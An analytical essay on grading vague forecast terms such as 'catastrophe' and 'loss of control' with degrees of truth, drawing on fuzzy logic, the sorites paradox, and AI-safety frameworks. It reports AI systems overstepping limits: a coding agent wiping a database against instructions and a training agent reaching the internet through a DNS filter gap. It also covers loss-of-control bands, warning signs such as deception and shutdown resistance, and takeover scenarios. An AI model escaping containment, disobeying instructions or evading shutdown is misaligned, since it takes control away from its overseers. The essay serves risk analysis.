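The most common complaint about degrees of truth is that they are too exact. In 1979 the philosopher Susan Haack objected that fuzzy logic brings back the artificial precision it was supposed to remove. We no longer have to say that a man of a certain height definitely is or isn't tall, but we have to say he is tall to degree 0.6 and not 0.5. Rosanna Keefe developed the objection in *Vagueness by Numbers* (1998). Nothing about the events or English usage seems to make 0.67 the right degree for 1,000 deaths and 0.66 wrong.

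We can't choose between the scales by ranking death tolls, because squaring every degree on the invented scale would leave the order unchanged. Keefe also argues that numbers like these may measure something other than truth. One man can be taller than another even when it is completely true that both are tall. Similarly, a higher death toll need not make "this was a catastrophe" any truer.

The psychologists' results give the objection some support. Rapoport and colleagues report that researchers disagreed about how much the numbers in a membership function mean. Goguen thought only their order was meaningful, while others thought the differences or ratios between them were too. Paired comparisons alone don't determine whether to use differences or ratios, because logarithms turn any set of ratios into a set of differences. Rapoport and colleagues preferred differences partly because the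 resulting values were more stable between sessions. That is a sensible reason, but the numbers still depend partly on the choice of model.

The objection matters in practice. Suppose a second site also uses a logarithmic scale but fixes its points at 50 and 1,000,000 deaths. Both points are defensible, since 50 is the current legal figure and someone who studies pandemics might have a toll of a million in mind. On this scale, 1,000 deaths have degree 0.30 instead of 0.67. The table compares this scale with the others.

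| Scale | 100 deaths | 1,000 deaths | 10,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, 10 to 10,000 (the invented scale) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Logarithmic, 50 to 1,000,000 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Straight line in deaths, 10 to 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |
| The imagined respondent | 0.22 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Ragin's method, crossover at 316 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Ragin's method, crossover at 50 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

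If both logarithmic scales are acceptable, the site could give an interval and say that 1,000 deaths are a catastrophe to a degree between 0.30 and 0.67. This is more honest than a single number, but the ends of the interval are just as exact, and a critic can ask why it starts at 0.30 and not 0.31. Giving each end its own interval leads to an infinite regress. One way to avoid this, which Rapoport and colleagues discuss, is to ask the same person many times and use the mean of the answers. This accounts for variation in one person's answers but doesn't show whose answers or which fixed points the site should use.

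According to Dietz (2019), in *Vagueness and Rationality in Language Use and Cognition*, Smith accepts part of the objection, granting that basic fuzzy theories are open to the charge that their precision is an artefact of the theory. His own theory allows many acceptable interpretations, which we can read as many acceptable membership functions, so 0.67 and 0.66 can both be acceptable degrees for 1,000 deaths. We can assert a claim without qualification if and only if it holds on all of these functions. If the six scales in the table are all acceptable, 1,000 deaths are a clearer catastrophe than 100, but it is unsettled whether 1,000 deaths are more a catastrophe than not.

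This seems a good defense of the theory, but a forecasting site that picks one of these functions and publishes it is making a rule, much as a legislature does when it writes "more than 50". A critic may then ask why the site doesn't just choose a threshold, which would be a simpler rule.

One reason is that an arbitrary choice matters less on a graded scale. Suppose an accident kills 75 people and injures nobody. Its toll would count fully under New York's current figure but not at all under the original one. If the forecasting site halved both its fixed points, to 5 and 5,000, the degree for 75 deaths would rise only from 0.29 to 0.39. The choice can still matter, since the two logarithmic scales in the table differ by 0.37 for 1,000 deaths. The site can reduce that problem by setting its scale early and not changing it while a question is open.

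### Two hundred deaths or five billion dollars

So far the scale measures only deaths. Suppose the site also counts financial losses, and one AI failure kills 200 people while another kills nobody but destroys $5 billion of property. The first has degree 0.43, but the second has no degree until someone decides how many dollars count as much as one death.

The legal and company figures imply rates, although their authors probably didn't intend any. Fifty people or $1 billion works out at $20 million a person. New York's original figures gave $10 million a person, and the legislature doubled that rate when it halved the number of people without changing the dollar amount. OpenAI's "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars suggest something like $100 million a person. At $20 million a person, the $5 billion loss equals 250 deaths and has degree 0.47, slightly more than the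 200 deaths. At $100 million, it equals 50 deaths and has degree 0.23, about half that of the 200 deaths.

The scale also depends on what counts as a loss. Under New York's amended law, a fall in the value of equity doesn't count as property damage. If an AI trading system drove down share prices and investors lost $40 billion, the property damage under that law could be zero.

The deeper worry is that no rate is even roughly correct. Many people would say that neither the 200 deaths nor the $5 billion loss is more catastrophic. If the two were exactly equal, 201 deaths would be more catastrophic than the loss, but people who hesitate over 200 deaths will usually hesitate over 201. So the two events seem to be neither equal nor ranked. Numbers between 0 and 1 can't represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or ranked.

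A degree theorist has at least two replies. The first uses Smith's many functions again. Some acceptable functions rank the deaths higher and others the money, so it is unsettled which event is the greater catastrophe. This treats the problem as more vagueness, which fits the case fairly well, but someone who thinks lives and property have no common measure will object that there is no comparison to be vague about. The second reply gives up the single scale. Goguen allowed degrees to come from structures in which some pairs of values have no ranking, and a site could similarly report one degree for deaths and another for money. That represents the facts accurately, but a score has to be a single number.

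If the site does combine the two, averaging is a bad method. An event with 10,000 deaths and no property damage would have degree 1 for deaths and 0 for money, and so an average of 1/2, although it is plainly a catastrophe. Taking the higher degree avoids this and matches the "or" in the laws, but it ignores the lesser harm. At $20 million per death, 100 deaths and a $2 billion loss get 1/3, the same as 100 deaths alone. Converting the money into deaths and adding gives the equivalent of 200 deaths and degree 0.43, which seems better if one accepts the rate. Taking the higher degree also requires a rate, because whatever loss the site puts at degree 1/3 is in effect its equivalent of 100 deaths.

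The invented site avoids the problem by counting only deaths, which is reasonable if the question's title makes that clear. "Will AI cause a catastrophe, measured in deaths, before 2031?" is clumsier than the original question, but less likely to mislead someone worried about the financial system.

### Above ten thousand deaths

Because the scale stops at 1, an event that kills 10,000 people and one that kills a billion both get degree 1. This fits the meaning of "catastrophic", but a reader who took the degree as a measure of severity would conclude that the two events were equally bad.

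The scale is also a poor measure of badness below 10,000 deaths. Going from 10 deaths to 100 adds 1/3, the same as going from 1,000 to 10,000, although the first step adds 90 deaths and the second adds 9,000.

Raising the scale's upper point doesn't fix this. If it were 8 billion deaths, roughly everyone alive, the logarithmic scale would distinguish between all possible tolls above 10 deaths. But 10,000 deaths would then be a catastrophe only to degree 0.34, which doesn't match how English speakers use the word. Ragin's curve never quite reaches 1, but it is nearly flat by a million deaths, and its values for a million and a billion deaths differ by less than 0.001.

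The loss matters most to people who have to set priorities. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to an event with 10,000 deaths, and another gives a 1% chance to an event with a billion. Their forecasts are the same on the scale, but the expected deaths are 100 and 10 million. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know the expected deaths, so the site should collect forecasts of the death toll alongside the graded question. It could also replace the scale with several threshold questions, as discussed in a later section.

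## Grading loss of control

Loss of control is harder to grade than catastrophe because there is no obvious quantity to count. Suppose the invented site adds a second question, "Will people lose control of an AI system before 2031?" A death toll can't settle it, because an AI system could kill people while doing exactly what its operators told it to do, and a system that nobody can switch off might never hurt anyone. Researchers who have tried to grade loss of control have mostly sorted events into bands.

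### Apollo Research's three bands

The most detailed grading comes from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They grade each event by its severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and its persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Interrupting the harm means both keeping the AI system from doing more damage and halting what it has already set in motion. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, without having to stand the fallen ones up again.

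Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees. The lowest, "Deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are easy to contain. "Bounded loss of control" covers events that do great damage and are hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict loss of control" covers events that are permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Stix and colleagues argue that Deviation doesn't really count as loss of control, and they leave it out of the rest of their report.

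To set the bands, they reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They looked for passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause some outcome, and found 40 that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of these were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 describe human extinction, two describe engineered pandemics and two describe the failure of essential infrastructure. The others describe a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case in which AI manipulates people.

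Money served as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. Disasters that hurt more people tend to cost more, as studies of wars, pandemics and hurricanes suggest, and so do disasters that last longer, such as long blackouts. For half the scenarios the researchers found a published estimate of the damage, and for the other half they made a rough calculation themselves. They then converted each estimate to a position from 0 to 100:

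position = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(550 trillion)

A loss of $1 is at position 0, and a loss of $550 trillion is at position 100. The 12 scenarios range from $30 billion, at about position 71, to $550 trillion.

Because the scenarios contain little information about persistence, the researchers used the same dollar figure on both axes. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, and the two-dimensional graph contains only one measurement. Suppose an engineer switches off the AI trading system within the hour, after it has wiped out $40 billion of savings. The formula still places it at 72 for both severity and persistence. Stix and colleagues grant that the two qualities can differ, but think they roughly match in these 12 scenarios. That is plausible for extinction, which is both severe and permanent, but much less so for the smaller events that a forecasting site would have to judge.

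The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion, or position 62. It comes from the US government's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment, which set minimum losses for an event of national importance. The minimum was $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues took the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation. The lower figure, with the same adjustment, would have put the line at 55.

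The researchers support the lower line by noting that none of the 12 scenarios falls below it, and infer that "loss of control" doesn't apply to smaller events. This is weak evidence, because people seldom work out detailed scenarios in which an AI system causes a loss of only $10 million. The upper line, between Bounded and Strict, marks existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The researchers found no dollar figure for that in the literature and drew the line only as an illustration.

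In a footnote, they ask readers not to treat any of the boundaries as exact. Apollo Research's summary of the work, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), also calls the taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp".

### Using bands to settle a question

Bands help people who have to respond to an incident. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. An emergency response, like a legal duty to report, needs a threshold, even a rough one, and ranking cases from minor to extreme helps with planning.

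The bands are less useful to a judge on a forecasting site. An event that costs $1.39 billion is a Deviation and one that costs $1.41 billion is a Bounded loss of control, although they are only 0.04 of a point apart on Apollo's scale. Degrees of truth are supposed to avoid such abrupt changes. If the judge instead follows the footnote and treats the line as approximate, they cannot tell which band an event costing $1.2 billion belongs in. The bands are also very wide. The largest loss in the Bounded band is roughly 390,000 times the smallest.

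The bands also don't show how true it is that people lost control. Being the middle band doesn't make "Bounded" equivalent to a degree of 1/2. We can't take the degree from the position on the axis either. A loss of $1 million has position 41, and few people would say that every million-dollar software failure is a loss of control to degree 0.41. The axis starts at $1 because the logarithm is zero there, which is unrelated to the meaning of "loss of control".

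### Whether people can regain control

Before choosing a scale, the site has to decide what "loss of control" means, and published definitions differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both define it by whether people can regain control. The definitions in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the RAND report and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, don't use this criterion.

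| Text | What has to happen | Whether people can regain control |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI systems operate outside anyone's control | Only at extreme cost, or not at all |
| Singapore Consensus | Advanced AI systems operate outside human control | No clear path |
| EU Code of Practice | People lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Not specified |
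| RAND, by Somani and colleagues | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results | Not specified |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any of several faults, such as disobeying instructions or subverting a shutdown mechanism | Not specified |

Suppose an AI agent that looks after a company's servers locks out the administrators. After three days they cut the power and restore the system from a backup, which costs $200,000. People lost control on a literal reading of the EU Code, because for three days nobody could direct the agent or shut it down. They did not lose control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because getting it back was cheap. This disagreement is about what "loss of control" means, so a scale cannot resolve it, just as a scale cannot resolve whether a purely financial loss is a catastrophe.

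Stix and colleagues argue against reading the EU Code so literally. The code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, so they doubt that its drafters meant to include minor failures. That seems a fair reading of the code as a legal text, but it still includes no condition about recovery. A short and very expensive failure would count under the code even if people regained control easily.

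The International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control changed between editions. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues noted that this left open whether cases where recovery is difficult and costly would count. The 2026 wording makes clear that they do. A question that refers only to "the definition in the International AI Safety Report" could therefore be resolved differently depending on which edition the judge uses.

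The definitions also differ on whose control matters. Suppose criminals steal a model and run it on their own computers, where it does everything they ask. Its developer can no longer direct it or shut it down, but the criminals still control it. People can also lose control without an AI system gaining any. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that this could happen if AI disrupted things so badly that nobody was in charge, and adds that work on the subject often doesn't define control at all.

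### A scale based on the cost of recovery

Once the site has chosen a meaning, it can grade any terms that are still vague. The International AI Safety Report's definition uses the term "extremely costly", which has no sharp boundary, so the site might use the cost of regaining control, C, in dollars. By analogy with the death scale, the degree could be (log10 C − 6)/6, limited to the range 0 to 1. The degree would then be 0 for a cost of $1 million or less, 1/2 for $1 billion, and 1 for $1 trillion or more. It would also be 1 if regaining control is impossible.

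The end points are as open to challenge as those for deaths, but the scale separates recovery from damage. C covers only what people spend or give up to regain control. The trading system that an engineer switches off within the hour gets 0, despite the $40 billion of losses. If a system copies itself onto computers around the world and keeps running there, and nobody can ever find all the copies, it gets 1 even if it does no harm. Some people will find that last result odd, but it follows from the definition, which doesn't require that anyone be hurt.

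Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a framework on the same definition but treats "extremely costly" and "impossible" as different in kind. If recovery is only costly, governments need plans to contain the system. If it is impossible, they can only prepare beforehand to prevent the situation. He thinks preparation can move a scenario from one class to the other, for example by giving people a physical means of shutting power plants down quickly. The same behaviour by the same AI system could therefore be a complete loss of control in one country and a partial loss in a better-prepared one. Both a trillion-dollar recovery and an impossible one get degree 1 on the invented scale, so a site that uses Gruetzemacher's distinction would have to report it separately.

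The scale grades only half of the definition. The other half, "outside of anyone's control", can also be partly true, for instance when a system follows its operators' orders on some matters and ignores them on others.

### Warning signs and weakening controls

Other gradings measure what happens before control is lost. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven warning signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and sets warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the signs appear only in research settings. Level 2 can include isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 can include several incidents that show a consistent pattern. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, strategic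 concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5 the means of control have fundamentally failed and corrective measures don't work.

The levels mostly grade how far the warning signs have spread, so Level 3 doesn't mean that people have lost three-fifths of their control, just as a high terrorism alert doesn't mean that part of an attack has taken place. The levels are also hard to apply to a single event. If an AI agent deletes a company's database, the deletion is an isolated incident, which suggests Level 2, but it is also measurable harm, which is on the list for Level 4. That list ends in "and/or", so it's unclear whether one item is enough. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level.

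*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from the engineering of safety-critical systems such as aircraft. It models control as a loop in which a controller gives commands to a process and receives information about what the process is doing. People lose control when the process leaves its safe limits, but the loop may have been getting worse long before that. For example, staff may grow complacent because nothing has gone wrong, or their understanding of the AI system may fall out of date after an update. These weaknesses can build up unnoticed until some event combines with several of them to cause a failure.

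The quality of control comes in degrees, but the event of losing it may be sudden. A car's brakes can wear down over years, but the driver loses control on one particular bend. The quality of control may also be easier to measure. A forecasting site could ask in what share of surprise drills a company's staff shut down an AI system within a minute. The answer would help define "reliably" in the EU Code's definition, although a company could have poor drill results for years and never lose control of anything.

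### Losing control without an event

Sometimes control is lost with no clear turning point. Following a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, the Singapore Consensus describes "gradual disempowerment", in which AI systems could slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence until people no longer had meaningful control of their own institutions. Gruetzemacher counts this as an accidental loss of control, in which people depend on AI for so long that they lose necessary skills, or can't agree to switch the systems off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a small example of skill loss from a clinical study, in which clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it.

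Gradual disempowerment fits degrees of truth better than the other cases in this section, because a yes-or-no question would need a date on which control was lost, and there is no such date. Suppose a country hands its tax office, hospitals and power grid over to AI systems, and officials gradually stop checking what the systems do. Taking back control would cost $10 million in 2027, $1 billion in 2029 and $100 billion by the end of 2030. On the invented scale, the degree to which people have lost control rises from 0.17 to 0.50 to 0.83.

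Control shrinks as it becomes harder to take a task back from AI. The cost scale comes closer to measuring this than the share of decisions that AI makes, because handing over a task isn't the same as losing control of it. A manager who lets software run the payroll can usually take the job back next month. But that difficulty is hard to estimate when nobody has tried to take a task back, and people may disagree about whether a country that is happy with its AI tax office has lost anything.

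Most of the other gradings don't cover such a case. Stix and colleagues leave out disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method, and a slow change that made everyone richer would produce no economic loss to plot. The International AI Safety Report sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI, and focuses on AI systems that actively undermine control. The Singapore Consensus includes both. A site therefore has to state whether passive loss counts before it can grade the country above, because the degree is 0.83 if it does and the question doesn't apply otherwise.

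### Three real cases

On 20 September 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was training got onto the internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent was practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter for the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

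In 2025 a coding agent wiped a company's production database although its user had told it to change nothing. Stix and colleagues give this as an example of a Deviation. The Singapore Consensus describes highly autonomous agents in two projects, Conway and Moltbook, and says these agents can earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running.

| Case | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Apollo's bands | Cost-of-recovery scale |
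|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wipes a database | Counts, because it disobeyed an instruction | Deviation | 0 |
| Research model reaches the internet | Counts, because it went beyond its intended scope | Deviation, unless the total cost passed $1.4 billion | 0, or more if the 11-day pause counts as a cost |
| Agents that pay their own way | Unclear, because this may be what their owners intended | Deviation so far | Depends on whether one grades a single agent or all of them |

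Graders would disagree most about the research model. Someone who looks only at the affected run will say that OpenAI stopped it and that regaining control cost very little. Someone else may count the pause as part of the cost. If the pause cost a hypothetical $50 million, the degree is 0.28. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI later ended internet access during frontier training altogether. It is debatable whether that was part of regaining control or a precaution against the next incident.

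Accounts of the shutdown also differ. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch failed. In the passage that IANS quotes, OpenAI describes "a gap in our controls over network restrictions" and says that it stopped the run. Both can be correct, since staff can stop a system by other means after a switch fails. A failed switch would matter a great deal under the EU Code's wording, because people who can't count on it have lost the ability to shut the model down *reliably*. On the cost scale, the failure would matter only if it made recovery more expensive.

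With the self-funding agents, the dispute is about whether anyone lost control at all, since their owners may have released them on purpose. The Singapore Consensus allows that a deliberate release could lead to loss of control, but an owner who never tried to keep control has arguably not lost it. The site also needs a rule for whether to count one agent or every agent of that kind, much as it needed a rule for which deaths belong to the same event. Stopping one agent may be as easy as asking a hosting company to close an account, but stopping all of them after thousands of people have released them might be very expensive.

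### Christiano's warning of a takeover

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board, told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an "AI takeover" within three years. Unlike most people who use the phrase, he defined it. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes him describing a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. In that situation, anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

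That is an extreme case under most of the definitions above. If even a president is powerless, people can't regain control at all, so the degree on the cost scale is 1. The right band on Apollo's scale is less certain. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover in his sense could happen without any deaths. Human extinction is the standard example of Strict loss of control, which suggests that a takeover people survive belongs in a lower band. But Stix and colleagues also describe the upper line as the point where humanity loses control over its future "in an absolute sense", and a takeover would cross that line. Their dollar measure doesn't settle which band applies, because an economy run by AI systems might be growing fast.

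Christiano's definition describes a state of affairs, so it doesn't require a coup or any other single event. A slow handover could also meet it, provided the systems were pursuing goals of their own. The definition still has borderline cases. Suppose AI systems run most of the world's economy, and governments could stop them only by cutting off electricity to whole continents for months. That would cost well over $1 trillion, so people have lost control to degree 1. But it is less clearly a takeover, because a president who can give that order has far more power than a citizen facing an army. It is also a borderline case of takeover if AI systems rule one country while people remain in charge everywhere else.

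This matters when others repeat the warning in different words. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) covered the lectures under a headline about AI "outsmarting human control". An AI system that evaded its monitors for an afternoon would arguably fit that description without coming close to a takeover.

Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He put the chance for the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He also sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI will within a year be powerful enough to overthrow the government, as Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*. This last figure is higher than 10% because it concerns what AI could do, and a system able to overthrow a government might not try.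 All three figures are credences, so the coin flip means an even chance of a complete takeover, not certainty that AI systems will end up half in charge.

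## Combining graded statements

Many forecast questions combine several conditions. The answer to "Will AI cause a catastrophe before 2031?" depends on both how bad an event was and what caused it, and each condition can be partly met. Suppose that in the accident with 100 deaths, the AI system running the plant made the fatal error, but an operator ignored an alarm and could have prevented the deaths. The accident was catastrophic to degree 1/3, and on the judge's scale for causation, AI caused it to degree 0.8. The site needs a single degree for "catastrophic and AI-caused", and logicians have several ways to calculate it.

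### Rules for "not", "and", "or" and "if"

Three systems are in common use, and they differ mainly in how they define "and". The minimum system, which goes back to Kurt Gödel in logic and Zadeh in fuzzy set theory, makes a combined statement as true as its least true part. The product system multiplies the degrees. Łukasiewicz's system adds up how far each part falls short of complete truth and subtracts the total from 1. In the table, c is the degree of "catastrophic" (1/3) and a is the degree of "AI-caused" (0.8).

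| Statement | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not catastrophic | 1 − c = 0.67 | 1 − c = 0.67 | 1 − c = 0.67 |
| Catastrophic and AI-caused | smaller of c and a = 0.33 | c × a = 0.27 | c + a − 1 = 0.13 (never below 0) |
| Catastrophic or AI-caused | larger of c and a = 0.80 | c + a − (c × a) = 0.87 | c + a, but never above 1 = 1 |
| If AI-caused, then catastrophic | c = 0.33 | c ÷ a = 0.42 | 1 − a + c = 0.53 |

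In all three systems, an "if" statement is completely true when its second half is at least as true as its first half. "If it was catastrophic, then AI caused it" therefore gets 1, because 0.8 is more than 1/3. This "if" depends only on the two degrees, so it doesn't imply that one thing led to the other.

The systems give the same results as ordinary logic when every part has degree 0 or 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of fuzzy logics in general. Their results differ in borderline cases, and the differences grow with the number of clauses. If a question has five clauses and each is true to degree 0.8, the whole is true to degree 0.8 by the minimum rule, 0.33 by the product rule and 0 by Łukasiewicz's rule. No reasonable rule for "and" can give more than the minimum, because adding a condition shouldn't make a statement truer.

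The table calculates "not" by subtracting from 1 throughout, although in Gödel's own logic the denial of anything even slightly true is completely false. On the invented scale, an event with 11 deaths is a catastrophe to degree 0.014, so Gödel's "not" would make "it was not a catastrophe" completely false. Subtracting from 1 makes it true to degree 0.986, which is much closer to what people would say. In the version with only three truth values, the denial of a borderline statement is also borderline. Lawry (2015), in *Borderlines and Probabilities of Borderlines*, calls this perhaps the least controversial of the principles he discusses.

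### One death at a time

The best-known use of degrees of truth is to explain the sorites paradox, and that explanation relies on the rule for "if". On the invented scale, the paradox starts from the claim that 10,000 deaths are a catastrophe. After 9,990 seemingly undeniable steps of the form "if n deaths are a catastrophe, so are n − 1", it reaches the false conclusion that 10 deaths are a catastrophe. Each step uses only modus ponens, the inference from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B".

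A degree theorist can reply that the steps are only almost true. Under Łukasiewicz's rule, the step from n deaths to n − 1 falls short of complete truth by the difference between the degrees of the statements about n and n − 1 deaths. The shortfall is about 0.000014 for the step from 10,000 to 9,999. The largest, for the step from 11 to 10, is about 0.014, so every step is at least 0.986 true. But the shortfalls add up to 1/3 over the 9,000 steps from 10,000 deaths to 1,000, another 1/3 over the 900 steps from 1,000 to 100, and another 1/3 over the 90 steps from 100 to 10. Their total is 1, so the argument does not guarantee the conclusion any degree of truth above 0.

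This explains both why the argument is tempting and why it fails. People accept each step because they treat something almost true as true, which is harmless if they do it once. The drawback of this explanation is that a conclusion reached by modus ponens can be less true than any of the premises, so a long argument may be unreliable even if nobody can point to a bad step.

The other two rules for "if" don't explain the temptation nearly as well. In the minimum system, the step from 101 deaths to 100 is only 1/3 true, although it seems as undeniable as the others. In the product system, the steps near the top are almost fully true, but the step from 12 deaths to 11 has degree 0.52 and the step from 11 to 10 has degree 0. A theorist who wants this solution to the paradox therefore has a reason to use Łukasiewicz's "if".

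The wording of the steps also matters. In ordinary logic, "if n deaths are a catastrophe, so are n − 1" is equivalent to "it is not the case that n deaths are a catastrophe and n − 1 are not". But under the minimum rule for "and", the second version is only about 0.5 true near 316 deaths, where the degree of "catastrophe" is 1/2. Brian Weatherson argued in 2005 that people find the second version even more convincing than the first, which would be a problem for a theory that makes it much less true.

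Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach (2011), in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, tested this by asking 243 students at the University of Calgary to rank four sentences by how persuasively each expressed the vagueness of "heap" or "rich". Contrary to Weatherson's prediction, 63% ranked the "if" version above the "not both" version. But 67% ranked "not both" above an "either/or" version ("either X grains are not a heap or X − 1 grains are"), although the minimum and maximum rules make those two equally true. The students were not allowed to rank two versions as equally persuasive, and they may have preferred whichever sentence was easier to read. The result removes one argument against degrees, but it is weak evidence for them.

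### Fine's objection

The main logical objection to degrees of truth is that statements can be connected in ways that their degrees don't capture. Fine imagines a blob of colour on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and small" is borderline too, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both. If we move the boundary of "pink", the boundary of "red" has to move with it. Fine calls such links penumbral connections, after the penumbra, or half-shadow, of borderline cases around a vague word.

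Apollo's bands for loss of control are connected in this way. An event that costs about $1.4 billion is on the border between "Deviation" and "Bounded loss of control". The two labels can't both apply to it, even though we may not know which one to use.

The simplest penumbral connection is between a statement and its denial. The statement that the 100 deaths were a catastrophe is true to degree 1/3, and its denial is true to degree 2/3. By the minimum rule, "this event was a catastrophe and it was not" is therefore true to degree 1/3. Fine thinks this combined statement is surely false, and Timothy Williamson has raised the same objection to fuzzy theories.

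Suppose a second accident also kills exactly 100 people and is like the first in every relevant way. By the minimum rule, "the first accident was a catastrophe and the second was not" also has degree 1/3. Yet whatever "catastrophe" means, it must apply to both accidents or to neither. A degree theorist can't fix this by stipulating that all contradictions are false, because the sentence is about two different accidents and so isn't a contradiction.

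Replacing the minimum with another truth-functional rule doesn't solve the general problem. An event with 316 deaths is a catastrophe to degree 1/2, so the statement that it was not a catastrophe also has degree 1/2. A truth-functional rule uses only the degrees of the two parts, so it must give the same answer for "it was a catastrophe and it was a catastrophe" as for "it was a catastrophe and it was not". Fine would say that repeating a statement shouldn't change its truth, so the repetition should have degree 1/2, while the contradiction should have degree 0. No truth-functional rule can give both results, so a degree theorist has to give up one of these judgements or truth-functionality.

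### Łukasiewicz's strong "and"

The strong "and" in the table above makes every contradiction completely false, because the degrees of a statement and its denial always add up to 1, and subtracting 1 leaves 0. It also gives the right result for the two accidents, where 1/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 0. Using it in the "not both" version of the sorites steps makes that version exactly as true as the "if" version, which answers Weatherson.

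The drawback is that the strong rule also gives 0 to many statements that have no such connection. Serchuk and colleagues repeat John MacFarlane's example of Jim, who is borderline bald and borderline tall. If each description is true to degree 1/2, the strong rule makes "Jim is bald and tall" completely false, although most people would think it about as true as each of its parts. Similarly, if an event that killed 316 people was a catastrophe to degree 1/2, and AI caused it to degree 1/2, it would not be an AI-caused catastrophe to any degree, and a forecaster who thought she had been half right on both counts would get no credit.

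Repetition is also a problem. "The 100-death event was a catastrophe and it was a catastrophe" gets 0, although each half has degree 1/3. Question writers often include clauses that overlap, and "catastrophic and deadly on a large scale" might count much the same shortfall twice.

Łukasiewicz's logic has two kinds of "and" (Kettinger 2025, *t-Norm Logic*). The weak one takes the minimum of the clauses' degrees, and the strong one follows the rule in the table. A judge could use the weak "and" for Jim and the strong "and" for contradictions. But English has only one word for both, and a judge can't tell from the degrees which to use. The judge would first have to notice whether the clauses were connected, which is the information Fine says is missing.

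### Edgington's verities

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington gives up truth-functionality instead. Her degrees, which she calls verities, measure how close a statement is to being clearly true, and they follow the same mathematical rules as probabilities. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the verity B would have if we took A to be clearly true.

This handles all the examples so far. If we take it as clearly true that the event was a catastrophe, "it was not a catastrophe" has verity 0, so the contradiction gets 1/3 × 0 = 0. If we count the first accident as a catastrophe, we have to count the second as one too, so "the first was and the second was not" also gets 0. Repeating a statement gives 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. Jim's baldness has no bearing on where we draw the line for "tall", so "bald and tall" gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is above 0 but below the 1/2 some people would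 want.

Verities also show how the three rules for "and" are related. If two statements have verities of 1/3 and 0.8, the verity of their conjunction can be anything from 0.13 to 0.33. It is 0.33 when every way of drawing the boundaries that makes the event catastrophic also makes it AI-caused, 0.13 when the two sets of boundaries overlap as little as possible, and 0.27 when they are independent. The minimum rule therefore gives the top of the range, the Łukasiewicz rule gives the bottom, and the product rule gives the value for independent statements. In a related result, Lawry (2014), in *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases*, uses three-valued logic to derive the minimum and maximum rules from probabilities in the special case where the only uncertainty is about how sharply or vaguely to interpret the language.

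The first drawback is extra work. Someone who knows that "catastrophic" has degree 1/3 and "AI-caused" has degree 0.8 still can't work out the verity of the conjunction without knowing how the two are connected. That connection is less obvious here than it is for "pink" and "red". For instance, a judge who counts indirect deaths may get a higher toll but a weaker causal link, which would raise the degree of "catastrophic" and lower that of "AI-caused".

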